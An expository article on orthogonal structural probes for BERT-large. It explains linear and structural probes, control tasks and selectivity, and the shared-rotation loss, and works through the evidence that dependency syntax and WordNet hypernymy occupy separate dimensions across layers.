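# Orthogonality Constraints on Probes and the Separation of Linguistic Features in Neural Networks

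## Hidden states, probes, and what it means for two features to be separate

A neural language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. BERT-large, which Google published in 2018 and which researchers in this area have studied more than most models, has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers each. Nobody chooses in advance what these numbers represent, but hidden states still encode linguistic features, which are properties of the text such as a word's part of speech or its depth in the sentence's syntax tree.

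Researchers detect such features with a probe, a small model trained to predict the feature from hidden states while the language model stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the method to around 2015, when two groups predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

One probe gives evidence about one feature, but the same 1,024 numbers encode every feature at once. Putting an orthogonality constraint on several probes is one way to study how the features share this space, including whether syntax and word meaning occupy different parts of it. Stating that question precisely takes a little linear algebra.

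### Subspaces and linear probes

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, such as h = (3, 1, 2). All combinations of the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) form a plane, a two-dimensional subspace. Projecting h onto that plane sets its third number to zero, giving (3, 1, 0). The matrix that performs this projection has rank 2, where rank is the number of independent directions that remain after the projection.

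Two vectors are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, or equivalently, if their dot product is zero. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. The plane above is orthogonal to the third axis, but the line along (1, 0, 1) is orthogonal to neither because it makes a 45° angle with both.

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix A, adds a constant vector, and turns the result into a probability for each possible label. With 45 part-of-speech tags, A has 45 rows and so a rank of at most 45. These rows span the subspace that the probe uses, and any component of the hidden state orthogonal to that subspace has no effect on the probe's output.

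### The structural probe

Part of speech is a label on a single word, while syntax is a structure over the whole sentence. One standard representation of syntax is a dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. In "Dogs chase cats", the verb is the root, and both nouns attach to it. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, so each noun is at distance 1 from the verb, and the nouns are at distance 2 from each other. A word's depth is its distance from the root.

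Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the geometry of hidden states mirrors such trees. Their structural probe is a single matrix B. For words i and j with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, it predicts the tree distance as

(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)),

the squared length of the difference between the two hidden states after B has transformed them. A second version predicts the depth of word i as ‖Bhᵢ‖², the squared length of the transformed state. To train the distance version, Hewitt and Manning adjusted B by gradient descent so as to shrink the absolute gap between predicted and true distance, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence.

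In this example, each word of the three-word sentence has a made-up hidden state of three numbers, and B keeps the first two and drops the third.

| Word | Hidden state h | Bh | ‖Bh‖² | True depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dogs | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chase | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| cats | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

After the transformation, the squared distance from either noun to the verb is 1, and the squared distance between the nouns is 1 + 1 = 2. Those are exactly the tree distances. On the raw hidden states the numbers come out as 10, 10 and 2, which would put the two nouns next to each other and the verb far away. To get a tree out of the distances, Hewitt and Manning took the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the smallest total distance. After B, it links each noun to the verb, as it should. Before B, it links the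 nouns to each other. (One B happens to serve for both distance and depth in this toy case. In the real experiments each had its own.)

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Ordinary distances can't reproduce even a tree with a root and three children, because each pair of children would have to lie on a straight line through the root, on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all do that. Squared distances can reproduce any tree. If the root is at the origin and each edge is a step of length 1 in its own direction, orthogonal to all the others, then two words m edges apart are separated by m perpendicular steps, and by Pythagoras their squared distance is m. The toy example is this construction with two edges.

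On English newspaper text, the probe recovered 82.5% of the edges from layer 15 of BERT-large and identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time from layer 16. Simply linking each word to its neighbour recovers 48.9% of the edges. The same probe on a network with random, untrained weights over word vectors recovered 59.8%, so a fair part of the score does not depend on training the network. Hewitt and Manning also found that increasing the number of rows in B beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain. Syntax in this sense needs perhaps a tenth of the available dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for other features in the rest.

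In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, then tested them on sentences built to vary one thing at a time. Overall, the probes were much more accurate than the raw hidden states. But when adverbs put the subject and verb three words apart, accuracy on the link between them fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For links at depth 10 in natural text, the probes did about as well as the raw hidden states. The predictability of the words made little difference. The subspace that the probes find is therefore not purely syntactic, since they rely partly on how close words are in the sentence. This reliance could produce an overlap between a "syntax" subspace and a "word position" subspace.

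### The hypernymy tree

The other structure comes from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. A hypernym is a more general term, so "canine" is a hypernym of "dog", and "carnivore" is a hypernym of "canine". These links form a tree, again with distances and depths. The path from "dog" to "cat" goes up through "canine" to "carnivore" and down through "feline", so the distance is 4.

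*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) turned this into a probing task, alongside dependency syntax, for its orthogonal structural probe, a version of the structural probe that several tasks can share. The task used distances only between two nouns or two verbs, and depths for nouns and verbs. In "Dogs chase cats", there is therefore a lexical distance between the two nouns, but none between either noun and the verb. *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2021) later used the same two structures in nine languages.

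If the sentence becomes "Dogs and cats sleep", the dependency distance between the nouns drops from 2 to 1, but their hypernymy distance stays at 4. The dependency distance drops because the standard annotation links coordinated words directly. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked words up by dictionary form and part of speech, so context can affect the hypernymy distance only by changing one of those.

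### Why a good score can mislead

A probe that predicts part of speech with 97% accuracy may have memorized the part of speech of each word, so its score doesn't prove that the hidden states encode part of speech. Hidden states usually make it easy to tell which word they belong to, and a probe with enough parameters can store from its training data that "cats" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe memorises. Their control task assigns each word type a random tag and uses it for every occurrence of that word. If "cats" gets the tag for prepositions, every "cats" in the corpus counts as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag for each word. They built a similar control for dependency edges, where the probe has to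 identify each word's head. This control randomly assigns each word type a rule that its head is always the word itself, the first token or the last token. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They ran the comparison on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
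| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The nonlinear probe scores only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on part of speech, but more than 20 points higher on the control task, because it can memorise more. On dependency edges, it does better on the random rules than on real syntax. Reducing the rank to 10 improves selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, the usual remedy for probes with too much capacity, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a feature best. The linear probe scores slightly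 higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from that layer.

The hypernymy task is susceptible to this problem because its answers are fixed for each word and part of speech, much as control labels are fixed for each word type. A probe could succeed by identifying the word and memorising its place in WordNet.

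Belinkov points out that control tasks suit word-level features and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a more serious problem. A prompt-based probe that looked selective by other tests scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's explanation is that random labels do not guarantee that the representation is irrelevant to the control task, so the control score doesn't measure the probe alone. I think this is a reason to be cautious about reading selectivity as an absolute number, but less of a problem for comparisons between similar probes on the same hidden states.

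*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy, and newer work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Success depends on how early in the chain the state occurs, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The controls therefore shuffle labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than these controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

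### Three senses of "separate"

Even when a probe is selective, "separate" can mean at least three things when applied to two features. In the geometric sense, two features are separate if their subspaces are orthogonal. In the informational sense, they are separate if no probe can decode one feature from the other's subspace. In the causal sense, they are separate if changing one does not affect the model behaviour that depends on the other.

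In the toy sentence, word class and the tree are geometrically separate but not informationally separate. The third number is 5 for the verb and 2 for each noun, so word class has its own axis, at a right angle to the plane that holds the tree. But a probe given only that plane can still recover word class by adding the two remaining numbers, which gives 0 for the verb and 1 for each noun. This overlap comes from the language, because the root is always the verb in sentences of this pattern. Limisiewicz and Mareček make the same reservation about their own work. They take their results to show that BERT encodes the two trees separately, but they don't rule out a correlation between syntactic and lexical information.

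Whether causal separation holds depends on the rest of the network. If later layers read word class from the third number only, moving a hidden state within the plane does not change anything that depends on word class. If they use the sum of the first two numbers instead, the same move can change it. The hidden states are identical in both networks, so no probe can distinguish the two networks. Belinkov describes experiments in which a probe could predict a property that was of no use for the model's training task. Answering the causal question requires changing the model's internal states, for example through an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a hidden state with the value it takes on another input.

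Geometric separation can also fail when informational separation holds. For example, if two unrelated features have values a and b, the hidden state might be (a + b, b). Subtracting the second number from the first gives a, and the second number alone gives b. Each probe recovers only its own feature, but their directions, (1, −1) and (0, 1), lie along lines that meet at 45°.

Coenen and colleagues made an early claim that BERT keeps syntax and word sense in different subspaces. They multiplied a word-sense probe's matrix by a syntax probe's matrix and found that the product's singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes) fell to zero faster than those of either matrix alone. This is weak evidence, because multiplying a probe's matrix by its own transpose also makes the singular values fall off faster relative to the largest, even though no probe is orthogonal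 to itself.

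## How the orthogonality constraint works

Coenen and colleagues trained their syntax and word-sense probes separately and compared the matrices afterwards. Limisiewicz and Mareček made the comparison part of the training. Their orthogonal structural probe splits the matrix B of an ordinary structural probe into a rotation shared by all tasks and a separate list of weights for each task. The probe then represents the hidden states in the same rotated coordinates for every task, so a researcher can see from the weights which coordinates each task uses.

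### Splitting the probe matrix

A square matrix V is orthogonal if its columns all have length 1 and meet at right angles. In symbols, VᵀV = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by V rotates or reflects the space without changing any length or angle.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix B as UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D is zero off its diagonal. In other words, B first rotates a hidden state by Vᵀ, then stretches or shrinks it along each new axis by an entry of D, then rotates it again by U. Write Δ for hᵢ − hⱼ, the difference between the hidden states of two words. The predicted distance becomes

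(BΔ)ᵀ(BΔ) = ΔᵀVD(UᵀU)DVᵀΔ = ΔᵀVD²VᵀΔ.

UᵀU is the identity, so U cancels. The last rotation moves all the words together and can't change the distance between any two of them. If d is the list of diagonal entries of D, and vₖ is the k-th column of V, the prediction is

‖d ⊙ VᵀΔ‖² = Σₖ dₖ²(vₖᵀΔ)²,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The list d is the scaling vector. For depth, the same formula applies with a single hidden state h in place of Δ.

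With only one task, rewriting the probe's matrix B as a rotation and a scaling vector does not limit what the probe can predict. B affects the predictions only through the symmetric matrix BᵀB, which has 524,800 free entries. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 free parameters, and the scaling vector adds 1,024, which gives the same total.

Orthogonality is what gives the weights a meaning. If V could be any matrix, doubling a column vₖ and halving dₖ would leave every predicted distance the same, so the size of dₖ would say nothing about how much the task relies on that dimension. With columns of length 1, this trade is impossible. (A large weight can still reflect a dimension along which hidden states vary little, since the weight multiplies that variation.)

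### The loss

For a distance task o and a sentence of s words, the training loss is

(1/s²) Σᵢⱼ |d_T(i, j) − ‖dₒ ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²| + λ_O(‖VᵀV − I‖² + ‖VVᵀ − I‖²) + λ_S‖dₒ‖₁.

The first term is the ordinary structural probe's loss, where d_T is the true tree distance. For depth tasks, it averages over single words instead of pairs of words.

The second term is the orthogonality penalty. It uses squared Frobenius norms, each of which is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so the penalty is zero only when V is exactly orthogonal. Limisiewicz and Mareček set λ_O to 0.05 and found that values ten times smaller or larger gave the same degree of orthogonality.

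Limisiewicz and Mareček took this double penalty from Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), who designed it for the weight matrices of image networks in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* Those matrices are often not square, and a matrix with more columns than rows can't have columns that are all at right angles, though its rows can be. With both terms, at least one can get close to zero. The probe's V is square, however, so the two terms are always equal, because VᵀV and VVᵀ have the same eigenvalues. The double penalty is then the single penalty with twice the weight. Limisiewicz and Mareček report that it converged faster than the single version, and the doubled weight may be the whole explanation.

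The optional third term is the sum of the absolute values of the scaling weights (the L1 norm), which favours solutions in which a task uses few dimensions. Limisiewicz and Mareček left it out by default. In the experiments that included it, they switched it on only after the orthogonality penalty had fallen below 1.5. Otherwise the optimiser could lower the L1 term just by shrinking d and enlarging V to match.

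Many weights went to zero even without the L1 term. One likely reason is that no dimension can reduce the predicted distance, so one dimension can't cancel the error of another. A dimension unrelated to the tree mostly adds noise, so its best weight is close to zero.

### Training several tasks on one rotation

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes on eight tasks, distance and depth in each of four structures: the dependency tree, the hypernymy tree, the order of words in the sentence, and randomly generated trees as a control.

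1. They set up one matrix V of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers and eight scaling vectors of 1,024 numbers each.
2. They made batches of 12 sentences, each batch for a single task, and shuffled the batches of all tasks together.
3. For each batch, the probe multiplies the hidden states by Vᵀ and then by the scaling vector of that batch's task, and computes the loss.
4. The gradient of that loss changes V and that one scaling vector. The other seven do not appear in the loss.
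5. After any pass through the data that did not improve the loss on validation sentences, they divided the learning rate by 10. They stopped after three such reductions in a row without improvement.

After training, a dimension counts as used by a task if its weight is above 10⁻⁴. The exact cutoff hardly matters because the unused weights fell below 10⁻³⁰. Training on all eight tasks took about 35 minutes on one graphics card, compared with three to five minutes for a single task.

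The sentence "Dogs chase cats" is enough for a worked example with two tasks. As before, the nouns are at dependency distance 1 from the verb and 2 from each other, and their hypernymy distance is 4. Suppose the hidden states have three numbers, and training has found the rotation with columns

v₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, v₂ = (−2, 2, 1)/3, v₃ = (−1, −2, 2)/3.

The scaling vector is (1/3, 1/3, 0) for dependency distance and (0, 0, 1/3) for hypernymy distance.

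| Word | Hidden state h | Rotated state Vᵀh | Scaled for dependency | Scaled for hypernymy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dogs | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 0, −3) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| chase | (−1, −2, 2) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | not in the task |
| cats | (−3, 0, 3) | (0, 3, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

In the dependency column, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2. In the hypernymy column, the nouns are 2 apart, so their squared distance is 4. These distances are exactly correct for both tasks, which use different dimensions of the rotated space.

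Without the rotation, no scaling vector reproduces the three dependency distances, because the equations would require the second weight to have a negative square. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained a baseline with scaling vectors but no rotation, and it did much worse on every real structure.

Now add word order as a third task. In this sentence, the differences in position between the words are also 1, 1 and 2, so the scaling vector (1/3, 1/3, 0) fits word order as well as it fits syntax. The two tasks would use exactly the same dimensions, and the loss would not be any higher for it. No term in the loss contains two scaling vectors, so nothing forces tasks apart. If syntax and hypernymy end up on different dimensions, that is a finding about the hidden states and the annotated data. (Some separation is to be expected by chance: two tasks that each picked 100 of 1,024 dimensions at random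 would share only about ten.)

Separately trained probes do not allow this comparison. Each has its own V, so dimension 5 of the syntax probe and dimension 5 of the hypernymy probe are different directions in the space of hidden states, and large weights on both are not evidence of overlap. Even two training runs for the same task can produce different directions. In the dependency task above, v₁ and v₂ have equal weights, so rotating the pair by any angle within its plane leaves all the distances unchanged, and a second run could learn a different pair. Training one ordinary structural probe on all the tasks doesn't allow the comparison either, because it has a single set of weights and no way to assign a dimension to a task. Researchers can still compare separately trained probes as whole subspaces by measuring the angles between them.

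### What a shared rotation assumes

The constraint allows tasks to overlap but restricts how they can do so. The argument in the next few paragraphs follows from the probe's equations, but Limisiewicz and Mareček do not make it themselves.

For task o, the matrix BᵀB equals V diag(dₒ²)Vᵀ, so its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, are the columns of V. Since all tasks share V, their BᵀB matrices have the same eigenvectors. Symmetric matrices have a common set of eigenvectors only if they commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

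Two features at 45° fail this test. In two dimensions, let task A depend only on the direction (1, 0) and task B only on (1, 1)/√2. Their matrices, written row by row, are

M_A = [1 0; 0 0] and M_B = ½[1 1; 1 1].

Multiplying them in the two possible orders gives

M_A M_B = ½[1 1; 0 0] and M_B M_A = ½[1 0; 1 0].

These differ, so no shared V can represent both tasks exactly.

If V stays on the original axes, the scaling vector (1, 0) fits task A exactly. The best available match for M_B, by squared error in the entries, is ½[1 0; 0 1], which uses both dimensions but still gives wrong distances. It predicts a distance of 1 both for two words that differ by (1, 1), where the true distance is 2, and for two that differ by (1, −1), where the true distance is 0. Turning V towards task B's direction improves the fit for B but worsens it for A. With the best scaling vectors, the total squared error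 over both tasks is ½ at every angle of V, so rotation only moves error from one task to the other.

When V lies halfway between the two directions, 22.5° from each, the same single dimension is best for both tasks. A joint probe limited to one dimension per task would then show complete overlap, even though the features are 45° apart. A second dimension reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Extra dimensions could recover more of the accuracy in real hidden states, because these have many more dimensions and may store the same information several times.

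The joint probe can represent two directions as identical or orthogonal, but nothing in between. A finding that two tasks use disjoint dimensions is therefore more conclusive than a finding that they share some. If the tasks use disjoint dimensions and each does as well as it would alone, then orthogonal subspaces that suffice for the two tasks exist. If they share dimensions, their subspaces may partly coincide, or may only be at an angle of less than 90 degrees. A drop in accuracy from separate to joint training suggests that the assumption of identical or orthogonal directions does not hold, but doesn't show how it fails. Two tasks can conflict even when they use the same plane, if one stretches it along the axes and the other along the diagonals.

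Eight unrestricted probes have 8 × 524,800, or about 4.2 million, free parameters. The assumption reduces this to 531,968 for the joint probe, according to Limisiewicz and Mareček's formula, although they print 523,766, which is close to the number for the rotation alone.

The restriction comes from requiring V to be orthogonal. If V only had to be invertible, two tasks could always share it without loss. In the 45° example, the new coordinates could be x and (x + y)/√2, one for each task. But separate coordinates would then no longer imply orthogonal subspaces.

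Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) measured the effect of this extra freedom in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They transformed a language model's sentence representations and trained one block of coordinates to group sentences with the same grammatical template and another to group paraphrases. Their score is 1 if only the intended block retrieves the matching sentence and 0 if the other block does equally well.

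| Transformation | Syntax | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering the original dimensions | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A rotation separated syntax from meaning nearly as well as the less constrained invertible map did, at least in this model (Pythia 410M according to the table's caption, GPT-2 XL according to the text). The gap was much larger in the image model Swin-Base. On a measure of how selectively a subspace retrieves images of the same style, where 1 means no selectivity, the rotation scored 7.2 and the invertible map 16.1. Requiring orthogonality may therefore have little effect on the separation of syntax and meaning but reduce separation substantially in other cases.

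In their later work on nine languages, Limisiewicz and Mareček shared scaling vectors across languages instead of rotations. Each task had one scaling vector for all languages, and each language had its own rotation. This assumes that the task has the same shape in every language once the space is rotated, which is weaker than assuming that it occupies the same subspace. They estimate that learning a rotation for a new language takes between 100 and 1,000 annotated examples. On Chinese, the probe with a separate rotation attached fewer words to the right head than a fully shared probe at 100 examples (50.3% against 53.7%), but more at 1,000 (60.6% against 57.2%).

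### Convexity

Limisiewicz and Mareček acknowledge, crediting an anonymous reviewer, that their loss is not convex. A convex loss has no local minimum that is worse than the best one, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution. They contrast their loss with that of the ordinary structural probe, but the contrast holds only when the ordinary loss is treated as a function of BᵀB. It is convex in that matrix because the predicted distance is linear in it. It isn't convex as a function of B, which is what gradient descent changes. For example, with one dimension and a target distance of 1, the loss |1 − b²| is zero at b = 1 and b = −1 but rises to 1 at b = 0.

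Still, the joint probe has no equivalent convex problem, unlike the ordinary probe with a full-size B. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), and averaging matrices that share one set of eigenvectors with matrices that share another generally produces matrices that don't share eigenvectors. Limisiewicz and Mareček answer that their probes nevertheless do about as well as ordinary ones. They also ran each experiment six times, and the correlations varied little. This suggests that accuracy is stable, but two equally accurate solutions could distribute the tasks over dimensions differently, so the overlap counts need to be checked separately across runs.

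### Soft and hard constraints

The penalty on V is a soft constraint, so it discourages departures from orthogonality but doesn't rule them out. The same penalty can correspond to different angles between columns, depending on how the departure is distributed. When Limisiewicz and Mareček switched on the L1 term, the penalty was 1.5, which means the squared entries of VᵀV − I added up to 0.75. If that total were spread evenly over the million or so entries, every pair of columns would be within 0.05° of a right angle, but if it all came from one pair, those two columns would be only about 52° apart. The penalty fell quickly in early training and Limisiewicz and Mareček treat V as orthogonal, which is reasonable, but the total alone doesn't guarantee that each pair is close to orthogonal. Bansal and colleagues also proposed a penalty on the largest entry of VᵀV − I, which would limit the worst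 pair directly.

A hard constraint keeps the matrix orthogonal at every step. Bansal and colleagues decided against one partly because the methods of the time had to repeat an expensive singular value decomposition throughout training. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019), in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, removed most of that cost. They write the rotation as a matrix exponential,

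V = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …,

where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then Vᵀ = exp(−A), which is the inverse of V, so V is orthogonal whatever numbers A contains. In two dimensions, A = [0 −θ; θ 0] gives the rotation by the angle θ. An ordinary optimiser can adjust the entries of A freely, and every rotation is within reach. Reflections are not, but the probe doesn't need them, since reversing the sign of a column vₖ leaves the squared distances unchanged. Saha and colleagues used this parametrisation for their rotations. It would make the orthogonal structural probe exact, though no more convex.

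Hard orthogonality constraints have had mixed results in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and use orthogonal matrices to keep training signals from fading or exploding. In *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017) let the singular values of the recurrent matrix vary within a margin around 1, where a margin of zero means exact orthogonality. When the network had to copy symbols after a delay, wider margins generally sped up learning, but at a sequence length of 10,000 any margin above 0.001 slowed learning. When the task was to add two numbers seen far apart, the network failed to learn both with a margin of zero and with no constraint.

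This warning applies only weakly to probes. Vorontsov and colleagues write their matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V are exactly orthogonal and the margin applies to S. In the orthogonal structural probe, the scaling vector corresponds to S and can take any value, so making V exactly orthogonal would not remove the flexibility that helped their networks. Bansal and colleagues found that orthogonality helped image networks early in training but could slightly hurt at the end, so they reduced the penalty to zero. A probe has a different purpose and needs orthogonality most at the end of training, when a researcher reads the weights.

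### Two other ways to use orthogonality

Other methods apply orthogonality to different objects. One approach, used in iterative nullspace projection to erase a feature, finds directions for a single feature in succession. It trains a linear classifier, removes the direction that the classifier uses from the hidden states, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. Each new direction is at a right angle to the earlier ones, but these right angles give no information about how the feature relates to any other feature.

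Another design gives each of two features its own subspace and adds a penalty for overlap. If P and Q have orthonormal columns that span the two subspaces, the penalty can be ‖PᵀQ‖², the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between them. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces, 1 for two identical lines, and ½ for two lines at 45°. Unlike the shared rotation, this design can represent intermediate angles, but the penalty pushes them towards 90° during training.

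| Design | What must be orthogonal | Can two features share a direction? | Evidence that two features are separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal structural probe | The axes that all tasks share | Yes, at no cost | The tasks use different axes without losing accuracy |
| Directions found in succession | Successive directions for one feature | Yes | None, without a further test on the second feature |
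| Overlap penalty | The subspaces of the two features | Yes, at a cost | Accuracy stays high as the penalty grows |

Saha and colleagues use fixed blocks, which guarantee the orthogonality that an overlap penalty only encourages. Under a rotation, their syntax and meaning subspaces are orthogonal before training starts and remain so, whatever the model has learned. This orthogonality is therefore not evidence of separation, which has to be judged by how well each block performs its own task and how badly it performs the other's.

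## What jointly trained probes found

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes for their eight depth and distance tasks on every layer of BERT-large, using the English Web Treebank, a corpus of web text with annotated dependency trees. For word order, "depth" is a word's position in the sentence, and "distance" is the number of places between two words. They scored the probes by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions are in the same order as the true values and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

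### What sharing a rotation costs

These are the scores at the best layer for each task.

| Task | Ordinary structural probe | Orthogonal probe, one task | Orthogonal probe, all eight tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency depth | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Dependency distance | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Hypernymy depth | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Hypernymy distance | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.792 |
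| Random-tree depth | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| Random-tree distance | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
| Selectivity | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.726 |

Selectivity here is the average correlation on the six real tasks minus the average on the two random-tree tasks. The random-tree scores come from the training sentences, so they measure how much each probe memorised. The table leaves out the word-order scores, which were all close to 0.98.

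Sharing one rotation among eight tasks lowered the scores for the two linguistic distances by about 0.01 each, a small enough drop for disjoint dimensions to be good evidence of separation. The drop looks larger in the trees the probes produce. A probe for dependency distance alone recovered 82.5% of the edges, while the eight-task probe recovered 79.0%, which means about a fifth more errors. Nearly half of that drop occurred when only dependency distance and dependency depth shared a rotation (80.9%), so at least part of the conflict is between two syntactic tasks.

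The rise in selectivity from 0.673 to 0.713 comes almost entirely from lower scores on random trees. Since the orthogonal form doesn't limit what a single-task probe can represent, it must make memorisation harder to learn rather than impossible. The further rise to 0.726 is less certain, because scores for random-tree depth had standard deviations of up to 0.023 over six runs, and selectivity fell to 0.699 when the probes learned all the distances together or all the depths together. I wouldn't conclude that joint training itself reduces memorisation.

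### Which dimensions the tasks share

After jointly training probes on layer 16, Limisiewicz and Mareček counted the dimensions that each task used and the dimensions that each pair of tasks shared. The last column, which is not from their work, gives the overlap expected if each task's dimensions were chosen at random.

| Pair of tasks | Dimensions used by each | Shared | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
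| Dependency distance and hypernymy distance | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Dependency distance and position distance | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Hypernymy distance and position distance | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Dependency distance and dependency depth | 126 and 62 | 48 | 8 |
| Hypernymy distance and hypernymy depth | 131 and 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Dependency distance and random-tree distance | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |
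| Position distance and random-tree distance | 70 and 262 | 50 | 18 |

If the dimensions were chosen at random, each of the 126 syntactic dimensions would have a 131/1,024 probability of being among the 131 used for hypernymy distance. The expected overlap would therefore be 126 × 131/1,024, or about 16 dimensions, and the probability of no overlap would be about one in a hundred million. The other three pairings of a dependency task with a hypernymy task also had no dimensions in common.

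This baseline is rough, though, because training sets the axes and the weights together rather than picking dimensions from a fixed set. Hidden states also vary more along some directions than others, so some axes are more useful to any task. That pushes unrelated tasks towards overlap, which makes an overlap of zero more striking and an overlap of 23 less so. In the last row of the table, random trees share 50 dimensions with word position, almost three times the chance figure, even though they have no linguistic content. This may be because a probe can memorise a random tree only if it can tell the words of the sentence apart, and their positions are a convenient way to do that.

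But some of the separation between the two trees may also come from the tasks including different pairs of words. Hypernymy distance never compares a noun with a verb, so a direction that only distinguishes nouns from verbs is of no use for it, but could be very useful for finding the root of a sentence.

Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute the overlap between syntax and position to the fact that the relative positions of words often reveal which words are linked. The bias towards nearby words that Diego-Simón and colleagues found in ordinary structural probes fits that explanation. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, found the same bias in five more models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. It fell almost exactly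 in proportion to the logarithm of the distance for relations such as negation and auxiliary verbs, and less exactly for others. Some of the 23 shared dimensions may therefore reflect the probe's use of word distance as a shortcut rather than syntax itself, and the rest could still reflect features at an intermediate angle.

The zero overlap applies to two annotated structures, not to syntax and the lexicon in general, and Limisiewicz and Mareček allow that other annotations could produce some. The count also does not show whether the 126 syntactic dimensions contain information about hypernymy that the hypernymy probe did not need. Testing this would require training a hypernymy probe on those 126 dimensions alone.

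### Separation across layers

The same counts for four layers show where the separation holds. These are again the two distance tasks, with the chance figures added.

| Layer | Dependency dimensions | Hypernymy dimensions | Shared | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 109 | 551 | 43 | 59 |
| 6 | 81 | 346 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 | 126 | 131 | 0 | 16 |
| 24 | 463 | 173 | 82 | 78 |

Hypernymy is easiest to read around layer 6 and dependency syntax around layer 16, and the two structures are almost completely separate at both depths. Limisiewicz and Mareček describe the separation as weaker in the first layer and almost gone in the last. Comparison with chance suggests that the first layer separates them slightly better than that. Hypernymy distance uses more than half of all the dimensions there, so random selection would give more than the 43 shared dimensions found. In the last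 layer, the overlap is what one would expect if the dimensions for each task were selected independently.

Part of the overlap in the last layer may be due to memorisation. In that layer, the dependency probe shared 275 of its 463 dimensions with the random-tree distance task, compared with 30 of 126 in layer 16. A probe that can extract little syntax from a layer may rely instead on whatever identifies the words, and then its dimensions are no longer a good guide to where syntax is.

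Dependency distance and position distance shared more dimensions than expected by chance in all four layers, so their connection is not limited to layer 16.

### How few dimensions are enough

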